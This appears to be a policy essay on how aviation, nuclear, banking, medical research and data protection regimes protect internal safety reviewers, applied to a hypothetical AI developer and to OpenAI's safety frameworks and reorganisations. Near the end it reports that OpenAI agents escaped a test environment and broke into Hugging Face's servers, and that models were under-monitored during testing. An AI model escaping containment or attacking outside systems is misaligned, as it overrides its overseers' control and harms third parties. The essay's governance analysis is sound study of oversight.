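Congress responded to the MAX crashes with a December 2020 law that prohibits supervisors at companies that make large airliners from interfering with an ODA member's work. A supervisor who does so can personally face a civil penalty. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* defines interference as either blatant or egregious behaviour, such as threats, that a reasonable person would take as an attempt to influence the member improperly, or giving the member other duties that conflict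 with the delegated work. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* also requires the FAA to approve the members whom aircraft designers have selected since January 2022.

The law covers open threats better than quiet retaliation. A director of delivery who tells an inspector that she will regret holding up an aircraft has probably broken the law. But if her supervisor ranks her slightly lower in the next round of layoffs, she would struggle to prove that her inspection was the reason, and the ranking does not fit easily into either part of the definition.

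In 2019, Boeing announced that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer. In 2021, it separated the ODA unit's administration from the design engineers and business units and placed it under a new chief aerospace safety officer. In 2022, it appointed an ombudsperson to advise the unit's members.

The FAA panel spent a year examining the results of the restructuring, reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysing seven surveys and holding over 250 interviews. It concluded that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that Boeing could still punish members through their salaries and their place in the furlough order. Some members said they had been reassigned without asking to be after concerns about interference came up. Others had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old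 ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure.

Even the annual audit of members' work involved their company supervisors, who influenced their pay and careers. Boeing could not give the panel figures showing whether its measures were working. Its executives' incentives had changed only slightly, and product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022.

Protecting ODA members from interference also made some engineers reluctant to discuss compliance with them, and some people interpreted heated technical arguments as interference. The restriction can therefore deprive reviewers of information that an embedded colleague would hear informally. The panel's answer was to teach members and managers that mentoring and early help with a design are allowed. Boeing also had trouble replacing experienced members who left, and a reporting line cannot make up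 for a shortage of people who understand the aircraft.

The panel also found that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's own oversight team and ODA members, without consulting either. Reviewers who depend on a regulator for protection are exposed to pressure if the regulator also wants the product approved.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the review panel's recommendations in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). A year later, FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee from outside the company's Organization Designation Authorization unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX in time for its delivery date, although the member had determined that it did not meet the standards. This happened nearly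 three years after Congress banned such interference. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The regulator evidently still considers delegation workable, as long as it can check the results and take the power back.

### Quality assurance at nuclear plants

The main US rule on quality assurance at nuclear plants is Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations. Its first criterion covers the people who check, audit and inspect others' safety-related work to verify that it was done correctly. The Code of Federal Regulations requires them to have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them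 "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

The rule does not require outsiders. Because plants and construction sites vary widely, a plant's owner can use its own employees and choose its own structure, provided that the reviewers actually have the freedom the rule requires. Those responsible for carrying out the quality programme must also have direct access to the managers they need. Appendix B also limits self-review. Inspectors may not inspect their own work, and auditors may not have direct responsibility for the area they audit. Someone from the same organisation may verify a design, but not the person who produced it. Where the owner sets a mandatory hold point, work must stop until the owner's representative agrees to continue.

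Suppose a welding crew at a new plant is two weeks late. The inspector can work for the same company as the welders and still meet the rule, but he shouldn't report to the construction manager who needs the welds finished by Friday. If he reports to a quality manager who answers to a vice president, the arrangement may comply. That depends on how the vice president behaves when construction falls further behind, which you can't tell from an organisation chart.

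Appendix B did not protect inspectors during construction of the Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio, although it had been in force for over a decade. In 1981, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined the utility $200,000 for false quality records, harassment of inspectors and failures in the quality programme. The NRC halted safety-related construction the next year, and the owners eventually converted the nearly finished plant to coal. The NRC's power to stop the work limited the damage, because the reactor never ran.

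At another Ohio plant, Davis-Besse, workers found in 2002 that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC fined the operator $5.45 million. The nuclear rule frees quality staff from cost and schedule, but the NRC itself had agreed to let the plant delay an inspection by several weeks, and the agency's inspector general concluded that a major reason was to spare the operator expense.

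### The three arrangements compared

The table applies the seven conditions to a NASA engineer with technical authority, a Boeing ODA member, and a quality assurance employee at a nuclear plant.

| Condition | NASA | Boeing's ODA unit | Nuclear quality assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The technical chain appoints, sometimes with the project manager's agreement. | Boeing selects members, and the FAA must approve new ones. | The company decides. |
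| Pay | A federal salary. | Boeing decides, and the panel found that this still leaves room for retaliation. | The company decides, though a separate NRC rule bars retaliation for raising safety concerns. |
| Reporting line | A separate chain runs up to the Administrator. | The unit's management is separate from design and business units, but some members' day-to-day supervision had not changed by 2024. | The line must lead to a manager who can provide enough independence from cost and schedule. |
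| Access to information | Good, because many technical authorities work alongside projects. | Good in principle, but some colleagues avoid discussing compliance. | Staff must have the freedom to identify problems and direct access to the necessary managers. |
| Budget and staff | Separate from projects, with gaps that NASA set out to find in 2018. | Boeing provides both. Facilities are sufficient, but experienced members are leaving. | The company decides. |
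| Power over the decision | Disputes rise through both chains, and the Administrator has the last word. | A member can refuse to find that an aircraft complies, although FAA managers have overruled some decisions. | Staff can require fixes and hold work at set points, and the NRC can stop the plant. |
| Absence of self-review | Nobody should grade their own work, but some engineers hold two roles. | Members often have a second role as company experts. Duties that conflict with delegated work are unlawful. | Inspectors and auditors may not check their own work. |

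None of these organisations gives its reviewers the full set of protections. NASA has the best protections for reporting lines and funding, while Boeing's ODA members have the most direct power over whether a product can leave the factory. Nuclear quality staff have the clearest protection against reviewing their own work, but Appendix B leaves it to the company to turn "sufficient independence" into contracts and budgets.

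### What AI companies would have to do without

Boeing cannot deliver an airliner without a certificate, and a nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence. An employee who refuses to sign therefore relies on a power her managers do not control. In the United States, a model like Tern can be released without a licence. If Meridale's head of safety refuses her approval, the chief executive can change the release procedure that evening and launch the next day. Giving her the title of an ODA member would not help, because ODA members act for the FAA and she would have no such regulator to act for.

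NASA is a closer parallel because it approves its own crewed missions. Its technical authority gets its power from the agency's own rules, so Meridale could copy much of it without waiting for a law. Meridale's board could give the safety department a separate budget, require both chains to agree before a launch, and send unresolved disputes to the directors. But NASA is a public agency that depends on Congress for money, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended annual reports to Congress on NASA's reforms (chapter 9), whereas Meridale's directors would answer to shareholders who want sales.

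Engineers in these fields also have agreed standards. A NASA engineer who refuses a waiver can point to the requirement the project wants to break, and an ODA member can show which regulation an aircraft fails to meet. The head of safety knows that Tern's filter misses half of the dangerous requests, but she has no accepted standard for how many it may miss. Meridale would have to set its own limit in its safety framework. If the product head controls that limit, he can raise it to 60% and let her truthfully certify that the filter passes. Turcotte's point about margins therefore applies even more strongly to AI companies. The company should set the limits before anyone has seen the test results, and whoever reviews the model should also have to approve any change to them.

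Standards can also lag behind the product, as the FAA's guidance did with the MAX, and AI developers add new abilities to existing products all the time. A reviewer who can object only when a model breaks a written rule may be unable to object to its newest danger. NASA's formal dissent is useful in such cases because the objector needs a serious reason, but not necessarily a broken rule.

Aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power also have decades of accidents to learn from. Investigators collected pieces of Columbia and traced the damage to its wing, and engineers can test how a weld cracks. Attacks that Tern helped with would be hard to trace back to it, so Meridale's reviewers have to argue mostly from tests and predictions, which are easier to dismiss when a launch date is close.

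A long record can also mislead. Shuttles had survived foam strikes before the Columbia accident, and each safe return made the next strike look less alarming. Meridale's product head could similarly argue that the company's last three models had weak filters and caused no harm. The head of safety would have to ask whether anyone at Meridale would have known if they had caused harm.

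## How do banking, medical research and data protection law protect internal reviewers?

Banks don't need a regulator to approve each loan or trade, so a bank's risk officer has no certificate to withhold, unlike a Boeing employee acting for the FAA. Like Meridale's head of safety, she has to restrain her colleagues with whatever power her employer gives her. Regulators in banking, medical research and data protection have all tried to set a minimum for that power.

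### A bank risk officer with two superiors

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY covers bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets. The chief risk officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). The company must also pay the officer in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of its risks. The risk committee must be independent, deal only with risk management, and receive the officer's reports at least quarterly (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). A parallel rule for somewhat smaller banks bars anyone who worked for the company in the past three years from chairing the committee (Code of Federal Regulations).

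The second reporting line matters most when the chief executive agrees with the traders. If he wants to double a risky position and the risk officer objects, she can tell the directors at her regular meeting with them. But these provisions do not specify who can dismiss her.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addresses that in more detailed standards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *OCC Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards for Certain Large Insured National Banks* (2023), the board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and annual pay of the chief risk executive, who has unrestricted access to the directors. No executive of a "front line unit" may oversee the risk staff. The OCC defines such units broadly to include departments that earn revenue or cut costs, departments that help deliver services to customers,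 and departments that supply either with technology. At Meridale, the product head and the research head would each run a front line unit.

The OCC also specifies which disagreements risk staff must report. If they differ significantly with a front line unit about a risk, they must tell the chief executive and the board. They must also tell the board if they differ with the chief executive, or if the chief executive breaks the bank's risk rules or lets a front line unit break them. Under this standard, Meridale's directors would have heard about the dispute over Tern before the launch.

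These standards give directors more control over the reviewer's pay than the internal audit standards do, but they still place her one level below the chief executive. That would be a greater weakness at Meridale, where the chief executive approves every release.

The OCC proposed in the Federal Register (2025) to raise the threshold for the standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, because it considers them so prescriptive and burdensome that they may be justified only for the largest and most complex banks. The change would cut the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards*. The $50 billion threshold was still in force in late August 2026, according to a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *OCC Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards for Certain Large Insured National Banks*.

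A second change limits what examiners can do about a weak risk function. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) reports that since 2 November 2026, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) may issue a formal criticism only for a violation of law or for conduct that could cause material financial harm. They record lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which a bank need not correct or show to its board. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026) notes that the definition of harm covers capital, earnings and similar measures but not the quality of management. An examiner who finds a risk officer too frightened to object may therefore be unable to issue a formal criticism until the officer's silence could cause the bank material financial harm.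 The change does not bind the Federal Reserve, so it does not affect the dual reporting line in Regulation YY.

### Effective challenge

Banks also need people to check their mathematical models, such as those that predict how many borrowers will default. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked for "effective challenge" of these models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could find a model's weaknesses and get the model changed. The regulators thought effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Separation from the developers and well-designed pay would improve the challengers' incentives. Their influence would come from formal authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers.

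Suppose a bank builds a mortgage model on data from ten years of rising house prices, so the model may be unreliable when prices fall. A checker who shares the developers' bonus has a reason to ignore this problem, and a checker who doesn't understand mortgages may never notice it. A third checker might report it, but the bank keeps using the model anyway. All three reviews fail, though an organisation chart might not show what was wrong with any of them.

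The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC on 17 April, supersedes SR 11-7 and is even less specific about reporting lines. Effective challenge still requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But the regulators now add that the quality of a model's validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They also accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before anyone has validated it, provided that the bank explains the model's limitations to those concerned and considers controls such as restricting its use.

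The regulators are right that a separate department can do a poor review. But they attribute the revision to fifteen years of supervision and comments from the industry, and cite no comparison of banks that organised their reviews differently. Meridale's customers, unlike a supervisor with access to a bank's files, can't judge the rigour of a review directly, so they have more reason to consider its structure when deciding whether to believe the result. The Federal Reserve still lists misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict to manage.

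Supervisors also cannot criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too novel and fast-changing, so it would not cover a bank's use of Tern. The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, described in National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Under the framework, a person who oversees an AI system should have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject its output or halt it, and clicking an approval button may not count as oversight. The framework is not binding, and it concerns people who supervise a system in use, not those who decide whether to release it.

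### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The trades were made in London by the chief investment office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, and were so large that rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale. JPMorgan already had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, and the unit had its own risk officer, so the case is a useful example of how such arrangements can fail. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* goes further and takes the loss as evidence that they do not reduce risk, but one bank's failure is weak evidence for that, and the comparison of 72 bank holding companies suggests the opposite.

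JPMorgan's own review, published in January 2013, found that some of the unit's risk managers had not considered themselves independent of the unit's business. They had not felt able to ask hard questions or take their concerns to the bank's central risk department. The unit's risk committee met infrequently, and nobody from outside the unit regularly attended. Even a well-protected chief risk officer with two reporting lines could have learnt little from these people.

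In January 2012, the unit also exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose on a bad day. One of its employees had been developing a new model for this estimate, and the unit switched to it at the end of the month. The estimate fell by about half, so the unit was back under its limit without having sold anything.

A model review group from outside the unit had approved the new model. People on the trading side had pressed the group to hurry, and JPMorgan concluded in its review that this pressure may have made the group more willing to overlook flaws. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied figures into them by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made prices look less volatile than they were. The bank withdrew the model in May.

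In 2014 the OCC banned front line executives from overseeing risk staff, which addresses the first of these failures. The ban would not have helped the model reviewers, who did not work for the traders and seem to have given in to them on timing. A US Senate inquiry later counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Traders and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits.

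### A review board inside the hospital

Medical research has a stronger rule for when a reviewer refuses approval. In the United States, most federally funded research on people cannot start until an institutional review board (IRB) approves it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. An IRB may belong to the hospital or university whose staff want to do the research, and many of its members may work there.

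The federal regulation, 45 CFR 46, requires an institutional review board to have at least five members. At least one must have a scientific background and at least one a non-scientific background. At least one must have no other affiliation with the institution and no close relative affiliated with it. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not take part in the review. The board decides by a majority of those present.

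The outside member has less power than the requirement might suggest. A meeting needs a majority of the members and at least one non-scientist, so it can go ahead without her unless she is the only non-scientist available. If she attends, four employees can outvote her. She can still ask questions the employees have stopped asking, such as whether a patient would understand the consent form.

The institutional review board's power comes mainly from section 46.112, which lets officials of the institution stop research the board has approved but doesn't let them approve research the board has not approved. Suppose a drug company offers a hospital $4 million to run a trial, and the board refuses because the consent form leaves out a risk of liver damage. The dean can ask the researchers to rewrite the form and apply again, but can't let them start without the board's approval. If the board had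 approved the trial, the dean could still have cancelled it because the hospital had too few nurses. The board can also suspend research that is causing unexpected serious harm.

I think this is the best idea in the three fields, because it lets managers be more cautious than the reviewers but not less. Managers still have influence, since the institution chooses the members, pays the staff and can decline to reappoint a difficult chair. The section also doesn't specify which IRB must approve a study, so a sponsor refused by one board may be able to go to another. The FDA considered making researchers disclose earlier refusals but dropped the idea in 2006.

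The bar on conflicted members also doesn't address conflicts of interest held by the institution itself. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The head of the institute that ran the trial had founded a company with an interest in the institute's work, and the university also held shares in the company. An IRB had approved the trial, but federal regulators said the researchers had failed to promptly report serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and rules about who can vote don't help a board that doesn't receive such reports.

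### Too weak or too strict?

In 1998, the inspector general of the US health department reported that institutional review boards (IRBs) reviewed too much, too quickly and with too little expertise, did little to follow up on approved studies, and faced conflicts that threatened their independence. In a 2006 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Eric Campbell and colleagues reported that about 36% of the board members they surveyed at academic medical centres had a financial relationship with industry. About 15% of those surveyed said their board had considered a study sponsored by a company they had ties to or by its competitor, and fewer than 60% of that group always disclosed the tie. The ban on conflicted members evidently relied on them to report their own conflicts. A repeat survey in 2014 found that disclosure had improved.

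Moving the board outside the institution creates the problem Gujarat's pollution auditors had, because commercial IRBs charge for reviews and researchers or sponsors can choose among them. In 2009, GAO investigators invented a surgical gel and a company to make it, then submitted a fake trial to three such boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. Defenders reply that a commercial board earns its fee whatever it decides, meets more often than a hospital's volunteers, and loses business if regulators punish it. The two rejections fit that defence fairly well, but the sponsor needed approval from only one board.

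Other critics think the boards obstruct useful research. Carl Schneider, a law professor, argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that they delay and distort research while preventing little harm. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had sent one low-risk study to the boards of 43 veterans' clinics. One board exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 insisted on a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. A board gets the blame if a volunteer dies in a study it approved, but nobody can identify a patient who might have lived if it had approved another study sooner.

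Defenders reply that the boards work mainly by demanding changes before approval, which refusal rates don't show, and that local members know the local patients. The government conceded part of the complaint about inconsistency, and since January 2020 it has required most federally funded studies that run at more than one US site to rely on a single board. It is harder to tell whether the boards protect anyone. GAO reported in 2023 that the two responsible federal agencies had not assessed the boards' effectiveness, about half a century after Congress began requiring them.

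### Results the sponsor can't see

An IRB mostly judges a trial's plan, but many large drug trials also have a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians who judge the results as they come in. The committee sees how many patients have died or fallen ill in each group, while the sponsor and the treating doctors usually do not know who is receiving the drug. A separate statistician prepares the figures. At intervals, the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, often using limits set in advance.

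Keeping interim results secret from the sponsor protects the trial from people who want it to succeed. A sponsor that saw a disappointing trend halfway through might be tempted to change which patients it recruits or how it measures success. Secrecy also lets the committee reach a view before the sponsor can argue about the numbers.

In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib told the company that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, but it stopped the trial and abandoned the drug almost immediately. Such committees can only recommend stopping a trial, not legally require it, and the sponsor generally selects and pays their members. But if a company continues after such a warning, there is already a written record of the excess deaths.

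Meridale's staff build and test Tern together, so the company could not copy this fully. But it could reserve a set of tests for an outside team, which would send the results to the head of safety first. The product head would see them only after she had written down her conclusion, so he could not explain the failures away while she was still deciding.

### The data protection officer

European law gives data protection officers some of the strongest personal protection of any internal reviewers, although they have almost no power over the decisions they review. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large amounts of sensitive data, to appoint an officer. The officer, who can be an employee, advises the organisation, checks its compliance and deals with the regulator.

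Under Article 38 of the GDPR, an organisation must involve its data protection officer early and provide the necessary resources and access to data. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Suppose an insurer wants to buy data on customers' sleep, and its data protection officer concludes that this would be unlawful. The chief executive can't order her to change her conclusion or cut her bonus because of it. He can still buy the data, but the company remains responsible for obeying the law and may have to explain to a regulator why it ignored her.

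Article 38 also allows the officer to have other duties, as long as they don't create a conflict of interests. In *X-FAB Dresden* (C-453/21), decided on 9 February 2023, the EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as a conflict. A chip maker's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The company removed him as officer in 2017 at the request of a regional regulator, and he sued.

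The court held that a conflict may exist when the officer's other duties would have him determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data. National courts must decide this case by case, based on the organisation's structure and rules. Germany's Federal Labour Court applied the test that June and upheld the removal. A works council decides which employee data it will request and how it will use them, and its chair could not independently check those decisions. Nobody had to show that he wanted to misuse the data. A works council chair probably cares more than most managers about employees' privacy, but he would still be reviewing decisions he had helped make.

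The case also concerned dismissal. The GDPR forbids dismissing the officer for doing the job, whereas German law required just cause for any dismissal. The court let countries keep the stricter rule if it doesn't prevent an organisation from replacing an officer who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. The German rule is easier for an officer to use because, under the GDPR alone, a company that wants to remove her can announce a reorganisation and leave her to argue about its motive.

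In April 2020, the Belgian data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and internal audit. The company argued that those departments only gave advice, but the authority answered that, as their head, he was responsible for how they used personal data, so nobody independent was checking that use. A company in Meridale's position might well put one executive everyone trusts in charge of safety, compliance and audit, and it would have the same problem.

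### Copying the rules at Meridale

Meridale's board could adopt the banks' dual reporting line and the OCC's rule on reporting disagreements in a single resolution. These changes would not make the directors less keen on sales or help them understand a capability test. They would also protect only the head of safety, so the two testers who write the risk report could still keep their doubts to themselves, as staff in JPMorgan's investment office did.

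The one-way veto would change more, because the chief executive could delay or cancel a model the reviewers had cleared but could not release one they had refused. Meridale would have to define what the veto covered. If it covered only public release, the company could use a dangerous model internally for months, and if it covered only new models, the product head could present Tern's successor as an update. The veto would also give the chief executive a strong reason to appoint agreeable reviewers, so it would work only if the board controlled appointments. The reviewers might refuse too often, though letting them grant conditional approval, such as release to vetted customers only, would reduce that risk. Unlike a hospital, which can't repeal section 46.112, Meridale could drop its veto at any time.

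The head of safety's contract could protect her from dismissal. A clause requiring just cause and the board's consent would serve her better than a promise not to dismiss her "for performing her tasks", because under that promise she would have to prove the chief executive's motive. The chief executive could still sideline her without dismissing her. The clause would also protect a lazy or mistaken reviewer, which is a reason to give her a long fixed term instead of a permanent post.

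Meridale could ban incompatible roles by adapting the test from *X-FAB*. Nobody who decides how the company trains, safeguards or sells a model would review that model. The head of safety would fail this test for Tern because her department built its filter. The test covers only what a person decides at work, so it would allow a reviewer who decides nothing about Tern but owns shares worth three years' salary.

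## Whom do safety reviewers inside AI companies answer to?

Meridale's directors could adopt any of these rules in an afternoon, but few real developers have published anything similar. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research nonprofit SaferAI scored each of twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers published their reasons for the scores, with supporting quotations.

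Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that matched the best practice in the group on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This was the widest gap of the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be invented. If so, companies with low governance scores could improve them without waiting for new research.

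The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out its safety framework. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. Yet METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the common commitments in these policies, so a company can evidently promise oversight without explaining who will do it.

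The scores measure what companies have written down. A developer with an outspoken audit team would score zero if it had published no description of the team, and a developer could score well by carefully describing a risk officer who never objects. Companies also revise these documents. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI published a second framework in May and announced in August that it was rewriting the first. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

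### A risk report at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of company leaders from different departments, carries out the main staff review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out SAG's role in judging capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Suppose OpenAI had built Tern. Before the release, its staff would run automated tests and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The SAG would decide whether Tern had crossed a danger threshold. The lower of the two cyberattack thresholds, High, covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Code for breaking into an office router might not meet that threshold, so the SAG could ask for a deeper investigation, perhaps with outside experts.

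If the SAG decided that Tern had reached High, it would also need a Safeguards Report on how well the filter works and how much risk remains. It could then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. With a filter that misses half the dangerous requests, the SAG would presumably choose the last option and might suggest releasing Tern only to vetted customers.

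The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person he designates. The framework does not prevent him from designating the head of product. Whoever receives the recommendation can reject it, accept the remaining risk and release the model. OpenAI does require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a model at the High threshold, but the person who wants to release the model may also make the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

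According to OpenAI, leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so the group can't delay a launch by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The chief executive can therefore choose the person whose opinion becomes the group's advice. OpenAI keeps terms short to bring in fresh views while retaining some experienced members, but a member who opposes a launch may then need the chief executive's approval to stay in the group the next year.

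Some of the SAG's powers are more substantial. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, which would stop a product head from avoiding review by calling a new model an update. It can also ask outside experts to assess the evidence. Any employee may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, so a chief executive who rejected the advice would find it hard to hide that from staff.

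Meridale's product head argued that a competitor's model could already do what Tern does. OpenAI has a rule for this argument, which lets it lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are useful, but the people who decide whether OpenAI has met them work for OpenAI, which would benefit from the change.

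The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties in California and the European Union. Its threshold for a severe disaster is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But it does not change the chain of command, and it refers readers to the older framework for details. OpenAI writes a justification for accepting a model's risks, informed by recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

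The two frameworks differ more on how OpenAI can change its own rules. Under the older one, the SAG reviews proposed changes and advises leadership, which decides. A chief executive could therefore change an inconvenient limit against the SAG's advice. Under the newer one, the legal department oversees changes, and material ones go to the SSC and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight. OpenAI must publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

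Both frameworks focus on the moment before deployment, which is too late to prevent some accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The 2025 framework allows for reviews during development, but only if OpenAI's own forecasts justify them.

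*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the executives had the power to act on the warning but weighed it against a schedule they were responsible for. Under a formal dissent procedure like NASA's, the employees could have required someone higher up to record and answer their objection.

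OpenAI has since added earlier checks. According to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model now needs one safety review to move from research to employee use and another to move from there to release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. That wording doesn't specify which ones the SAG will see, whereas the 2025 framework has it review every deployment the framework covers.

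### Safety staff under a research executive

The SAG depends on reports from OpenAI's safety staff, and in July 2026 the company changed who manages that staff. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report by Wired, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain took over as interim head and reports to Mia Glaese, whose job grew from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change, which suggests but does not establish that Glaese reports to him.

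Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety to be part of model development and to have an earlier, more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That is a good reason to put safety advisers on the development team, but it does not explain why the people who judge the finished model should have the same boss as its developers.

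Glaese's staff are in roughly the same position as Meridale's reviewer under the research head. They are separate from the product business, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, now runs. If Jain and the leader of a research team both report to Glaese, Jain's staff can review that team's work at the car industry's I2 level, because the two groups have different direct superiors. But the review would not meet I3, which requires independent management. Glaese would settle a dispute between the two groups before anyone above her had to know about it.

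Glaese has already had to weigh the two halves of her job, research and safety, against each other. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would not get enough access. Both concerns were reasonable. If research and safety had separate heads, the two executives could have argued the point in front of the chief executive. An executive responsible for both can settle it alone, and others may never learn how close the decision was.

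The combined role can also make it easier to stop dangerous work. In August, OpenAI held back training runs that did not meet its new safety requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Glaese said staff could not proceed until the runs met them, however long that took. An executive who controls research can enforce such a pause directly, while a separate head of safety would have to persuade someone else. However, OpenAI made this decision weeks after a public scandal, when its leaders had an obvious selfish reason to be careful. A pause over a risk that nobody outside the company had noticed would be a better test of the combined role.

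### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the account, then added on 18 August that an OpenAI spokesperson denied the company had disbanded the team. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

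Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks, and mainly dispute whether those people still form a team. Independence depends more on who assigns the leaders' work and decides their promotions. If Jain makes those decisions, the person assessing a model's ability to help with biological weapons has a superior in the safety department. If the head of a team that builds models makes them in practice, the assessor is closer to an embedded adviser. This is worth checking because some of Boeing's reviewers still took direction from their old supervisors after the organisation chart had changed.

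The Next Web also gives the case for splitting the work up, which is that a central team can end up filing warnings without acting on them. But with the work split, nobody may be responsible for a danger that crosses subjects, such as a model that could use its hacking skills to obtain biological data. The SAG could still combine the separate findings if they all reach it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

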